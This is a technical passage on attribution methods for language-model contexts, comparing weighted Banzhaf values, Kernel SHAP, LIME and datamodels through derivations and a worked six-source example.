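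The choice of p depends partly on the goal. A p near 1 is better for testing whether a response would survive the loss of a passage, and a lower p is better for finding redundant support, as long as the passages still make sense when separated.

The usage examples for context_cite, the software package from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, specify a model, a context and a query, but not a keep probability. Anyone comparing the package's scores with leave-one-out scores should first check the source code to see whether the installed version uses a keep probability of 1/2, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do in their experiments.

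### Estimating leave-one-out scores without random masks

For a short context, the simplest way to get the scores in the p = 1 limit is to delete one source at a time. The amount of computation becomes a problem when the sources are tens of thousands of single tokens. Liaw and colleagues' sketching algorithm is designed for this case and doesn't use random masks.

The algorithm relies on partial deletion. Liaw and colleagues give each token a dial that runs from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where the model's attention ignores it completely. The response score, which in their case is the log-probability of the response, becomes a smooth function of all the dials. They expand this function around the full prompt as a Taylor series, with a first-order effect for each token, second-order effects for pairs, and so on. The stability assumption says that the higher orders fade quickly.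 For every positive number B, the overall size of the order-r coefficients must be at most

α(B) / B^r

where α(B) does not depend on r. Taking B = 4, stopping the series after five orders leaves an error below α(4)/3,000 for any single deletion.

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, gives all the first-order effects at once. The algorithm estimates higher-order effects by differentiating further along random directions, then actually deletes the most uncertain tokens. For an error of ε, the number of evaluation calls grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run of the model and requires access to the model's internals, whereas random masking requires only the probability of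 the response.

Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short news items and asked what colour a heat-sensitive coating turns. Only the seventh item contained the answer. They deleted that item exactly, because its gradient was the largest, and sketched the other eleven in 128 trials. The estimated coefficients shrank over the four orders they examined, as stability requires, and the new sketches varied less between trials than an earlier type of sketch with the same budget. They call the test a proof of concept and note that twelve direct deletions might have been faster.

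The stability check also left out the most important passage, the seventh, because it measured the coefficients with that passage always present. Keeping it present is a legitimate step in the algorithm, but it means the check supports the assumption mainly for passages that mattered little. None of the passages repeated or completed another.

### Which keep probability is most robust to noise

Other work chooses p according to how noisy the scores are. Wang and Jia proved that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise when nothing is known about the noise. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), showed that the best choice of p changes once the noise has a known structure. In both papers, the scores are for training examples and the noise comes from the randomness of training.

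They assume what they call Kronecker noise. Every training example has two random factors, one that applies when the example is in the subset and one that applies when it is out. The error in a subset's score is the product of the relevant factors over all the examples. Write V_in and V_out for the variances of the two factors and C for their covariance, which must be smaller than both variances. Li and Yu define the most robust semivalue as the one whose scores have the smallest worst-case entropy, a measure of how spread out they can be. They prove that it is always a p-weighted Banzhaf value, with

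p = (V_out − C) / (V_out + V_in − 2C)

If the two variances are equal, the best p is 0.5, which agrees with Wang and Jia. If V_out is 1.5, V_in is 0.5 and C is 0, the best p is 0.75. Adding an example to the subset then reduces the noise in the scores, so the best p puts more weight on large subsets. Swapping the variances gives 0.25.

Simulated noise of this kind confirmed the formula, but the evidence from real training noise is weaker. With ten training examples, few enough to compute the values exactly, the fitted noise implied p = 0.526 on one dataset and 0.534 on another. Those values gave the most consistent rankings, but they are so close to 0.5 that they barely test whether the theory can identify the best p when it is far from 0.5.

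Li and Yu then ran larger experiments with 1,000 or 2,000 training examples and tried 21 values of p from 0 to 1. The rankings agreed best between random seeds at a p below 0.5 on 16 of the 20 datasets they list, above 0.5 on three and at exactly 0.5 on one. Some gains over the Banzhaf value were negligible, but others were large, such as a rank correlation of 0.96 against 0.73 on the gas dataset. Because they chose the best p for each dataset after seeing the results, the gains probably overstate what an analyst could achieve by choosing p in advance.

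In a second test, Li and Yu used the scores to find mislabelled training examples. They gave 20% of the examples wrong labels and flagged the lowest-scoring fifth. Detection worked best at p = 0.05 on 13 of the 20 datasets, and the best p for detection was seldom the one that gave the most consistent rankings. On the dataset 2dplanes, rankings were most consistent at p = 0.8, but detection worked best at 0.05, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.61, compared with 0.35 for the Banzhaf value.

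The formula for p has little direct use in context attribution, where repeated runs of a mask barely differ. Li and Yu also extend maximum sample reuse to masks drawn at any p, and that estimator does apply here. Their worst-case guarantee requires about 15 times as many runs at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5, which is far more pessimistic than the six-source example. The label-detection results suggest that the p with the most repeatable rankings may be poor at finding the passages that matter.

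## How kernel weights and two constraints give Shapley values

The unweighted regression does not estimate Shapley values at any keep probability p. In the six-source example, each A has a Shapley value of 2.2, and B and C have 2.0 each. The regression gives each A 2.2 only when p is about 0.42, and at that p it gives B and C 1.69 each. To get Shapley values, the analyst has to give each mask a weight that depends on how many sources it keeps, and require the surrogate to be exact for the full and empty contexts.

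### The Shapley kernel and its two infinite weights

For a mask that keeps k of the d sources, the Shapley kernel is

weight = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a regression with these weights returns Shapley values, and built an estimation method called Kernel SHAP on the result. They were improving on LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a linear surrogate to altered copies of the input. LIME also weights the copies, but its weights follow a rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values.

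With six sources, a mask that keeps one or five of them has weight 1/6, a mask that keeps two or four has weight 1/24, and a mask that keeps three has weight 1/36. Only the ratios between weights affect the result, so some papers leave out the factor d − 1.

For the full and empty contexts, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. To see what an infinite weight does, give those two masks a finite weight W and raise it. In the six-source example, where the total effect is 12.4, the coefficients sum to 10.6 when W is 0, 11.8 when W is 1 and 12.39 when W is 100. Any error on these two masks costs W times its square, so as W grows the best fit makes both errors vanish. The infinite weights therefore amount to two constraints:

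β₀ = g(no sources)

β₁ + β₂ + … + β_d = g(all sources) − g(no sources)

In the example, the constant must be −7 and the coefficients must sum to 12.4. The second constraint is efficiency.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists several familiar scores that other weights give when the fit has no penalty. Equal weights give Banzhaf values. Using only the masks that delete at most one source gives leave-one-out scores, and using only those that keep at most one gives single-source scores.

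### Why the constrained fit returns Shapley values

Charnes and colleagues solved this kind of regression in 1988 for any positive weights that depend only on the number of players, and showed that one choice of weights gives the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee found the parallel while writing their own paper. Covert and colleagues refer readers to both papers for proofs. There is also a short proof that compares two sources at a time.

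If we move a tiny amount from the coefficient of source j to the coefficient of source i in the best fit, the sum of the coefficients stays the same, so the constraints still hold. The prediction rises for masks that keep i but not j, falls for masks that keep j but not i, and stays the same for all others. Because the fit is already the best, a tiny move in either direction cannot improve it. The weighted residuals must therefore have the same total over the masks that keep i but not j as over the masks that keep j but not i.

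These masks come in pairs. Let T be any set of sources that contains neither i nor j. The masks T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j} keep the same number of sources, so they have the same weight, and the surrogate's predictions for them differ by exactly βᵢ − βⱼ. For the two totals to be equal, βᵢ − βⱼ must be the weighted average of

g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T ∪ {j})

over all the sets T. This quantity is i's lead over j when T is also present.

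To find the weights in that average, rewrite the kernel as

weight = 1 / [d × C(d−2, k−1)]

which is the same number. If T contains t sources, the two masks keep t + 1, so each has the weight 1 / [d × C(d−2, t)]. There are C(d−2, t) such sets, so together the sets of each size have a weight of 1/d. All d − 1 possible sizes of T therefore count equally:

βᵢ − βⱼ = (1/(d−1)) × Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T ∪ {j})] / C(d−2, |T|)

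The gap between two Shapley values has the same formula. Each T enters the Shapley value of i twice, once alone and once with j added, with the weights

1 / [d × C(d−1, t)] and 1 / [d × C(d−1, t+1)]

Subtracting the Shapley value of j from that of i cancels g(T) and g(T ∪ {i, j}). For each T, this leaves g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T ∪ {j}) multiplied by the sum of the two weights, which is 1 / [(d−1) × C(d−2, t)].

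So any two coefficients differ by the same amount as the corresponding Shapley values. The coefficients sum to the total effect because of the constraint, and the Shapley values do so by the efficiency property. Since the differences and the sums match, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

In the six-source example, B's average leads over A1 at the five possible sizes of T were −6.6, −2.3, 0.9, 3.0 and 4.0. Their unweighted average is −0.2, so B's Shapley value is 0.2 below A1's. Fair-coin masks weight the same five numbers in the ratio 1 : 4 : 6 : 4 : 1, which gives +0.35, so B's Banzhaf value is 0.35 above A1's. The same method puts B's Shapley value 0.2 above E's. If B's Shapley value is b, the three As have b + 0.2 each, C has b and E has b − 0.2. These six values must sum to 12.4, so b is 2.0.

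*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* gives an explicit solution for all weights that depend only on the number of players, and the same gap formula follows from it. But the paper prints the reciprocals of the Shapley weights, C(d−2, k−1) instead of 1 / C(d−2, k−1). Code that used the printed formula would give the most weight to masks that keep about half the sources, and in the example B would come out 0.59 ahead of A1 instead of 0.2 behind.

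### What happens without the constraints

The weights and the constraints do different jobs. The table shows the six-source example with each combination, fitted to all the masks.

| Weights | Constraints | A1, A2, A3 (each) | B, C (each) | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 1.65 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 10.75 |
| Equal | both | 1.925 | 2.275 | 2.075 | 12.4 |
| Shapley kernel | none | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 10.6 |
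| Shapley kernel | both | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 12.4 |

The Banzhaf values, in the first row, rank the As last. The Shapley values, in the last row, rank the As first, then B and C, then E.

The weights alone determine this order. The argument about moving a tiny amount between two coefficients works with or without constraints, so the gaps between coefficients match between the first two rows and between the last two. The constraints only shift every coefficient by the same amount.

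Some software may use the kernel weights without the constraints, for instance by giving the two infinite-weight masks a weight of zero. The ranking stays the same if the fit uses every mask, but the scores no longer sum to the difference between the full-context and empty-context scores. E gets 1.50 instead of 1.8. A seventh source with no effect on the response would get −0.21 instead of 0, so an analyst might conclude that it had made the response less likely. The surrogate also predicts 5.8 for the full context instead of the true 5.4.

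An analyst who has run the model on the full and empty contexts can repair the coefficients by subtracting their sum from the total effect, dividing the difference by d and adding the result to each coefficient. In the example this adds about 0.3 to each. The repaired coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit includes every mask, but with a sample of masks they are approximations that differ slightly from those the constrained fit would give.

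The second row of the table has the opposite problem for anyone who wants Banzhaf values. In 1998, Ruiz and colleagues studied least-square values, which are scores that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors while adding up to the total. The Shapley value is one of them. With equal weights, the result is the Banzhaf values plus a constant, the same 0.275 that Hammer and Holzman's second adjustment adds. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how to estimate this constant efficiently, which is one reason they use a regression without the constraint.

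*Least Square Approximations* extends the family and corrects a claim by Ruiz and colleagues that a unique best fit exists for any weights. A unique best fit still exists for some negative weights, but for others the problem has no minimum. The paper also proves that every linear score, meaning one where the score of a sum of games is the sum of their scores, solves some least-squares problem. This result is less informative than it sounds because the proof uses the score itself as the target of the approximation.

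### Which contexts the kernel emphasises

The kernel gives most of its weight to contexts that fair coins rarely produce. With ten sources, the weight divides up as follows.

| Sources kept | Share of the kernel's weight | Share of fair-coin masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | fixed by the constraints | 0.2% |
| 1 or 9 | 39.3% | 2.0% |
| 2 or 8 | 22.1% | 8.8% |
| 3 or 7 | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| 4 or 6 | 14.7% | 41.0% |
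| 5 | 7.1% | 24.6% |

Masks that keep a single source account for half of the 39.3%, and masks that delete a single source account for the other half. A Shapley value therefore depends heavily on what a source does almost alone and in an almost complete context. The smallest and largest sizes matter this much because the Shapley value counts every size equally, however few sets have that size.

Covert and Lee (2020) show in *Improving KernelSHAP* that, for any d, each source appears in exactly half of the masks drawn from the kernel. That is also true of fair-coin masks, but under the kernel the sources do not appear independently. With ten sources, a given pair appears together in 32% of masks, compared with 25% for fair coins. A mask that keeps one source is therefore more likely to keep the others. Comparing the average score with and without a source would mix its effect with theirs,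 so the analyst needs the regression to separate them.

### Drawing masks from the kernel or reweighting fair-coin masks

Fitting every mask is impossible for all but the shortest contexts, so Kernel SHAP samples masks in proportion to their kernel weights. To draw a mask, an analyst can choose k from 1 to d − 1 with probability proportional to 1 / [k(d − k)], then keep k sources at random. Two more runs give g for the full and empty contexts.

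The constraints then remove two unknowns. The constant equals g for the empty context, and the last coefficient equals the total effect minus all the other coefficients. An ordinary regression finds the remaining d − 1. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, remove the second constraint differently. They give every source an equal share of the total, then fit adjustments that sum to zero. In the six-source example, the shares are 2.07 each, and the adjustments are 0.13 for each A, −0.07 each for B and C, and −0.27 for E.

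Masks sampled from the kernel need equal weight in the regression, because the sampling already applies the kernel weights. Applying them again would square them. In the six-source example, A1's estimated value would then exceed B's by 0.85 instead of 0.2.

The alternative is to draw fair-coin masks and apply the kernel as weights in the regression. This lets an analyst reuse runs from an earlier Banzhaf estimate, and it can work for short contexts. With ten sources, though, a mask that keeps one source weighs 70 times as much as one that keeps five. In a sample of about 1,000 masks, roughly 20 would keep one or nine sources, and they would carry nearly 40% of the total weight.

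Longer contexts make this much worse. In the Antarctica example, nearly all fair-coin masks keep between 39 and 59 of the 98 sentences, but the kernel puts only about 8% of its weight there. It puts more than half its weight on masks that keep fewer than ten sentences or delete fewer than ten, which fair coins practically never produce.

The weights within the sample are also very uneven. A mask that keeps 34 sentences counts as much as 112 masks that keep 49. Of 1,000 fair-coin masks, about three would keep 34 or fewer sentences, or 64 or more, and those few would have an outsized influence on the reweighted fit, making it noisy. Even they are far from the masks that the kernel weights most heavily, so the fit also lacks data on the contexts that matter most to the Shapley value.

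Drawing masks from the kernel avoids this problem but creates others. With 98 sentences, about one run in ten would show the model a single sentence, and another one in ten would show it all but one. Single-sentence contexts are even less coherent than those drawn at a low keep probability, and a model given one is likely to fall back on what it learned in training.

### How accurately Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values

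Kernel SHAP's estimates approach the Shapley values as the number of masks grows, but it is hard to prove that they are correct on average for a small sample. Covert and Lee therefore derived a provably unbiased version, which uses the exact matrix of how often pairs of sources appear together instead of counting these pairs in the sample. It performed much worse than the original, which had almost no bias and far less variance, so they recommend the original.

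One likely reason is that the original fit can recover a linear g exactly from a modest number of masks. The unbiased version still has some sampling error in that case, because the exact matrix does not match the sampled masks.

On four tabular datasets, including census records and bank marketing data, the original method needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples when masks were not paired with their complements as when they were. The unbiased version without pairing needed 90 to 17,000 times as many as the original method with pairing. Those experiments deleted features by substituting values from other records, so the ratios may not carry over to passages of text.

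Covert and Lee also suggest stopping the sampling once the largest standard deviation of any estimate is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the six-source example that gap is only 0.4, so every standard deviation would have to be below 0.004. Much less precision is enough to show that all six passages matter about equally, but distinguishing 2.2 from 2.0 does require more runs than finding one dominant passage.

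Musco and Witter point out that sampling in proportion to the kernel is a heuristic. The kernel sets how much each mask counts in the full regression, which is different from how useful the mask is in a small sample. They instead choose the number of kept sources uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then use weights to correct for the difference. With ten sources, 22% of their masks keep one or nine sources, compared with 39% for Kernel SHAP. The corrected fit still estimates Shapley values, and its average error was about half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library. They also prove that a number of runs growing only slightly faster than d is enough for a fit nearly as good as the full regression.

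These guarantees apply to regressions with no penalty. Covert and Lee note that the SHAP library also offers a LASSO penalty. A penalised fit does not generally return Shapley values.

### Whether the scores need to add up

Lundberg and Lee argue that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the true score for the original input, which here is the full context. Together with the fixed constant, this gives efficiency, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls completeness. Missingness requires anything absent from the original input to score zero. Consistency requires that a source's score not fall if all its marginal contributions rise or stay the same.

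Every semivalue is consistent, because an average cannot fall when none of the numbers in it falls. Missingness imposes no constraint here, since every source is part of the original context. The Banzhaf value therefore fails only local accuracy, so this argument for preferring the Shapley value depends only on efficiency.

Efficiency is most useful when the analyst has a fixed amount to divide, as in payment schemes like MaxShapley. In the six-source example, the Shapley shares are 17.7% for each A, 16.1% each for B and C, and 14.5% for E. The analyst could rescale Banzhaf values to reach the same total, but then one passage's payment would depend on how often other passages repeat a fact. If ten passages stated the repeated fact instead of three, rescaling would raise E's score from 1.8 to about 3.8, even though E's effect on the response would not change. E's Shapley value would stay at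 1.8, and each of the ten copies would get 0.66.

Shapley values have their own weakness here, because a publisher can gain by submitting the same passage twice. If the publisher of A1 did this, there would be four copies of the fact, each scoring 1.65. That publisher's total would rise from 2.2 to 3.3, and the publishers of A2 and A3 would each lose 0.55. With unscaled Banzhaf values, 2-efficiency would keep the first publisher's total at 1.65, though the other two would still lose half their scores.

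Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value overall, partly because it divides the whole effect. But they accept that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use.

Scores do not have to add up to answer a question about deleting a passage. For passages deleted from the full context, the table compares the actual fall in g with the sum of their scores.

| Passages deleted | Actual fall in g | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of Banzhaf values |
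|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.65 |
| A1 and A2 | 0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| B | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B and C | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.95 |
| all six | 12.4 | 12.4 | 10.75 |

Shapley values predict the effect of deleting a single passage no better than Banzhaf values, and for A1 they are further off. They do better when the analyst deletes every copy of the repeated fact, because the Shapley values of the three As sum to exactly the drop in g. This match depends on the As not interacting with the other passages. If the model could use the repeated fact only when E was present, deleting the three As would still lower g by 6.6, but their Shapley values would sum to less because E would receive part of the credit. Efficiency guarantees a match only for the last row, where the analyst deletes the whole context.

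## What other ways of drawing masks estimate

Analysts also draw masks without using the Shapley kernel or keeping each part independently with one fixed probability. Some pick a new keep probability for every mask. LIME randomly chooses how many words to delete, and datamodels, a method for scoring training examples, keeps the same fraction of them in every mask. The p-weighted Banzhaf values explain what a regression on each kind of mask estimates.

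### The Shapley value as an average over keep probabilities

Write φᵢ(p) for the p-weighted Banzhaf value of source i. The Shapley value is the even average of φᵢ(p) over all p from 0 to 1:

Shapley value of i = ∫₀¹ φᵢ(p) dp

Guillermo Owen published this identity in 1972. To see why it holds, suppose each source arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. The sources then arrive in a random order, and a source's Shapley value is its average contribution when it joins those that arrived before it. If source i arrives at time p, each other source has already arrived with probability p, independently of the rest. Source i's average contribution at that time is therefore φᵢ(p), and averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value.

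The algebra agrees. A set of s other sources has weight p^s × (1 − p)^(d−1−s) in φᵢ(p), and

∫₀¹ p^s × (1 − p)^(d−1−s) dp = 1 / [d × C(d−1, s)]

which is the Shapley weight. In the six-source example, each A scores 6.6(1 − p)² at keep probability p, and the average of (1 − p)² is 1/3, so each A gets 2.2. B and C score 4p, which averages 2.0, and E scores 1.8 throughout.

The identity also explains why Shapley values satisfy efficiency. At each p, the scores sum to the slope of the average response score as a function of p, so averaging these sums over p from 0 to 1 gives the response score with the full context minus the score with the empty context.

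Marichal and Mathonet describe both the Banzhaf and Shapley values as centres of mass of the weighted Banzhaf values, that is, as averages over keep probabilities. For the Banzhaf value, each source has its own keep probability, and the average runs over all combinations of them. Each probability is uniformly random, so each source is kept half the time, independently of the others, as if by a fair coin flip. For the Shapley value, all sources share one keep probability p, which makes nearly full and nearly empty contexts much more common.

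### Why the two values differ only when three or more sources interact

As before, we break the response score down into amounts that belong to sets of sources. When each source is kept with probability p, each member of a set of t sources gets p^(t−1) times the set's amount. That multiplier averages 1/t over all p and equals 1/2^(t−1) at p = 1/2.

| Sources in the set | Share of the amount each gets, Shapley | Share each gets, Banzhaf |
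|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

The shares match for single sources and pairs, so fair-coin regression gives the Shapley values if no three sources interact. This is why B, C and E have the same score under both methods. The scores for the As differ because the repeated fact involves a set of three, with an amount of 6.6. Each A's Shapley value is 2.2, which is 6.6 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.55 higher than its fair-coin score of 1.65. With only two copies of the fact, each copy would score 3.3 under both methods.

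The breakdown also suggests an easy way to get Shapley values without the kernel. If at most four sources interact at once, each coefficient is a polynomial in p of degree three or less. By a standard result on numerical integration, the average of such a polynomial over 0 to 1 equals the mean of its values at p = 0.211 and p = 0.789. An analyst can therefore run an unweighted regression at each of these settings and average the coefficients. In the example this gives 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. Ten copies of one fact would break the four-source assumption, though the error would be much smaller than with fair coins.

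### Regression when the keep probability varies from mask to mask

Suppose we draw p uniformly for each mask, keep each source with probability p, and fit one regression to all the masks. The coefficients are close to the Shapley values but not equal to them, even though Owen's identity also averages over a uniform p.

The pair argument used for the Shapley kernel shows why. At the best fit, the gap between the coefficients of sources i and j is an average of i's lead over j, taken over masks that keep exactly one of the two. For a given p, the chance of a mask that keeps i, deletes j and keeps the set T of the remaining sources is

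p(1 − p) × p^|T| × (1 − p)^(d−2−|T|)

The part after p(1 − p) is the ordinary chance of drawing T. Averaged over T with those chances, i's lead over j is φᵢ(p) − φⱼ(p). The factor p(1 − p) then sets how much each keep probability counts:

βᵢ − βⱼ = (average of p(1 − p) × [φᵢ(p) − φⱼ(p)]) / (average of p(1 − p))

The average is over the distribution from which the analyst draws p. Values of p near 0 or 1 get little weight because they rarely produce masks that keep one source and delete the other, and only those masks allow a comparison of the two.

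With uniform p, the middle half of the range, from 0.25 to 0.75, gets 69% of the weight instead of 50%. The weighted average of 6.6(1 − p)² is then 1.98, so each A trails B and C by 0.02 and leads E by 0.18. Under the Shapley value, each A leads B and C by 0.2 and E by 0.4. The ranking at the top therefore changes even though the analyst sampled p uniformly, as Owen's identity seems to recommend.

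The rule determines only the differences between coefficients. When p is uniform, their level is also correct, and the regression returns 1.98 for each A, 2.0 for B and C, and 1.8 for E. For other distributions of p, the level can be wrong. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of runs at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 in one regression.

| | A1, A2, A3 (each) | B, C (each) | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
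| Average of the two separate regressions | 2.71 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 13.9 |
| One pooled regression | 2.38 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 12.0 |

The gaps between coefficients are the same in both rows, but pooling lowers every coefficient by 0.32. The pooled fit also compares the sparse masks with the dense ones. The average score is 9.44 higher at p = 0.9, where the masks keep 80 percentage points more of the sources, which implies that the coefficients sum to about 11.8. That comparison dominates the fit. A seventh source with no effect would get a coefficient of about −0.28.

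Subtracting p from each column before the fit prevents this. A kept source is then coded as 1 − p and a deleted source as −p, so every column averages zero at every p. Comparisons between sparse and dense masks therefore no longer affect the coefficients, and each coefficient is the average of φᵢ(p) weighted by p(1 − p).

### Where the shape of the Shapley kernel comes from

To get Shapley gaps from this regression, the distribution of p has to cancel the factor p(1 − p). The density must therefore be proportional to 1 / [p(1 − p)], which rises steeply towards both ends. A particular mask that keeps k of the d sources then has total weight

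∫₀¹ p^k × (1 − p)^(d−k) / [p(1 − p)] dp = 1 / [(d − 1) × C(d−2, k−1)]

The Shapley kernel, in the form used for the constrained proof, is 1 / [d × C(d−2, k−1)]. The two weights differ by the same factor for every mask, which does not affect a regression. The kernel's formula therefore comes from correcting for how few useful comparisons extreme keep probabilities produce.

The same integral gives the two infinite weights. For the empty context, the integrand behaves like 1/p near p = 0, so the area under it is infinite, and the same happens near p = 1 for the full context. The density's total area is also infinite, so it isn't a real probability distribution. An analyst who wants to sample from it has to cut off the ends. With p between 0.01 and 0.99, about half of the masks in the six-source example would be completely full or completely empty. For a fixed response, the full and empty contexts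 each need to be run only once.

### Recoding the masks to recover Shapley values

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the factor in another way. It scores training examples, so each mask selects a subset of the training data and each run trains a model on that subset. The score, called the average marginal effect, is φᵢ(p) averaged over a distribution of p that the analyst chooses. When that distribution is uniform, the score is the Shapley value.

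One of their experiments shows why they vary p. They planted 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and recorded how strongly the trained model gave a poisoned test image the wrong label. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not change this. The effect appeared only in subsets containing roughly 10% to 50% of the data. Leave-one-out scores would be close to zero for every image, and nobody could have known beforehand which single p would reveal the poisoned ones. Repeated passages in a context pose the same problem.

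Their regression uses neither zeros and ones nor constraints. For a mask drawn at keep probability p, each source's entry is

kept: 1 / (√v × p)

deleted: −1 / [√v × (1 − p)]

where v is the average of 1 / [p(1 − p)] over the chosen distribution. At p = 0.9, a kept source is coded as 1.11/√v and a deleted one as −10/√v, so the rare deletions count for more. The column averages zero at every p. Multiply it by the response score and average, and the p in each entry cancels the chance of that entry occurring. What remains is the mean score with the source minus the mean score without it, divided by √v. That difference is φᵢ(p), and every p now counts as often as the analyst draws it. The columns have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the regression coefficient is the average marginal effect divided by √v, and multiplying by √v recovers the effect itself.

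Truly uniform p causes trouble here because v is infinite. At p = 0.99 a deleted source already has an entry of −100/√v, and a few such entries can dominate a sample. Lin and colleagues therefore draw p between ε and 1 − ε. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and never falls when an example joins the subset, they prove that the errors in all the Shapley values, taken together as a vector, have length at most

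4ε + 2√(2ε)

For ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.32, which is large for scores that sum to at most 1. The actual error can be far smaller. In the six-source example, drawing p from 0.01 to 0.99 gives each A a score of 2.18 instead of 2.2 and leaves the other scores exact. If g is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error vector has length about 0.003.

An appendix to the paper gives a second coding that avoids large entries. It codes a kept source as √v × (1 − p) and a deleted one as −√v × p, which is the column with p subtracted, then multiplied by √v. To compensate, it draws p with the original density multiplied by 1 / [p(1 − p)]. When the target is the Shapley value, the new density is the kernel's with the ends cut off. Lin and colleagues got their best Shapley estimates with this version.

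They fit the regression with LASSO, assuming that only a few training examples matter. On simulated data and on a poisoned subset of the MNIST handwritten digits, their method had the lowest error of those compared when there were few runs. With more than 50 runs per training example, Kernel SHAP was slightly more accurate on MNIST. Few analysts could do that many runs when each one trains a model, but a context of ten passages needs only 500 short runs of a language model.

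Even accurate Shapley values may be a poor guide to which sources to keep. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that picking the training examples with the highest Shapley values can do no better than picking at random. One reason it gives is that duplicates all score highly, and adding up their scores ignores the overlap. The six-source example has the same problem. The three sources with the highest Shapley values, A1, A2 and A3, together give g = −0.4. The three with the highest Banzhaf values, B, C and E, give −1.2. Keeping A1, B and C instead gives 3.6.

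### LIME's way of deleting words

LIME's text version explains a classifier's output by deleting words from a document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes its default settings as of October 2020. LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of the document. For each copy, it picks the number of words to delete uniformly from 1 to d, where d is the number of distinct words in the document, then picks that many distinct words at random and removes every occurrence of each. With 5,000 copies, LIME's weak penalty on large coefficients has almost no effect, at least for documents of a few dozen words.

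LIME chooses the number of deletions uniformly, which is nearly the same as drawing p uniformly. A uniform p makes every number of kept sources from 0 to d equally likely, and LIME's sampler differs only in never keeping all d. Leaving out the full document doesn't change the gaps between coefficients, because the full document contains every word. If LIME weighted every copy equally, the coefficients of the As would again be 0.02 below those of B and C, and all the coefficients would be 0.13 higher than with a uniform p.

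LIME does not weight the copies equally, however. A copy with s of its d words deleted gets the weight

exp[ −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) ]

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. With six sources, a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.94, one that keeps three has 0.50 and one that keeps a single source has 0.06. The weight depends only on the number of deletions, so the pair argument still applies. The table shows what LIME would return for the six-source example with unlimited copies and no penalty.

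| Method | A1, A2, A3 (each) | B, C (each) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's sampler, equal weights | 2.11 | 2.13 | 1.93 |
| LIME's sampler, default weights | 0.73 | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| Independent deletions at p = 0.67 | 0.72 | 2.68 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

With its default weights, LIME behaves much like plain regression with p at about two thirds. It gives higher scores to sources that are needed together than to sources that repeat each other, and its scores are further from the Shapley values than those from the same sampler with equal weights.

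Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas provide a check on the general rule. Take a classifier that outputs 1 only when m particular words are all present. For long documents and a very wide bandwidth, each of those words should outscore any other word by

6 × [1/(m + 1) − 1/(m + 2)]

and their formulas for the two kinds of word give the same gap. (The simplified expression they print for the difference has a plus sign where subtracting their formulas gives a minus, but this barely matters for long documents.) For two words the gap is 0.5, and multiplied by 4 this gives the 2.0 that B and C score with uniform p.

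There is no principled way to set the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau are unhappy with the default. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A narrow bandwidth puts almost all the weight on nearly complete documents, while a wide one also gives weight to sparse ones, so a word that lowers the output in full documents and raises it in sparse ones could change sign. Before interpreting the sign of a LIME coefficient, an analyst should refit the same copies at several bandwidths, which needs no new runs of the model.

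### Masks that always keep the same number of sources

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues fit linear surrogates that predict a model's output on one test image from which training images the model was given. For each surrogate, every mask keeps exactly the same fraction of the training set. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and more classifiers on 10%, 20% and 75% subsets.

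With masks of a fixed size, the regression can determine only the differences between coefficients. If every mask keeps m sources, adding 5 to every coefficient raises every prediction by 5m, and lowering the constant by 5m cancels the change. In the six-source example with three sources kept, coefficients of 0 for each A, 0.9 for B and C and 0.7 for E fit exactly as well as 5, 5.9 and 5.7. Adding more masks of the same size does not help, because the same shift leaves their predictions unchanged too.

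Each gap is the average of one source's lead over the other at a single mask size. B leads A1 by 0.9 when the masks keep three of the six sources, compared with 0.35 under fair coins, which mix the sizes. The difference between the two designs shrinks in long contexts. If we added 92 irrelevant sentences to the example and every mask kept 49 of the 98 sources, B's lead would be 0.37. Keeping a fixed fraction of a large set is therefore nearly equivalent to keeping each source with that probability, apart from the undetermined constant.

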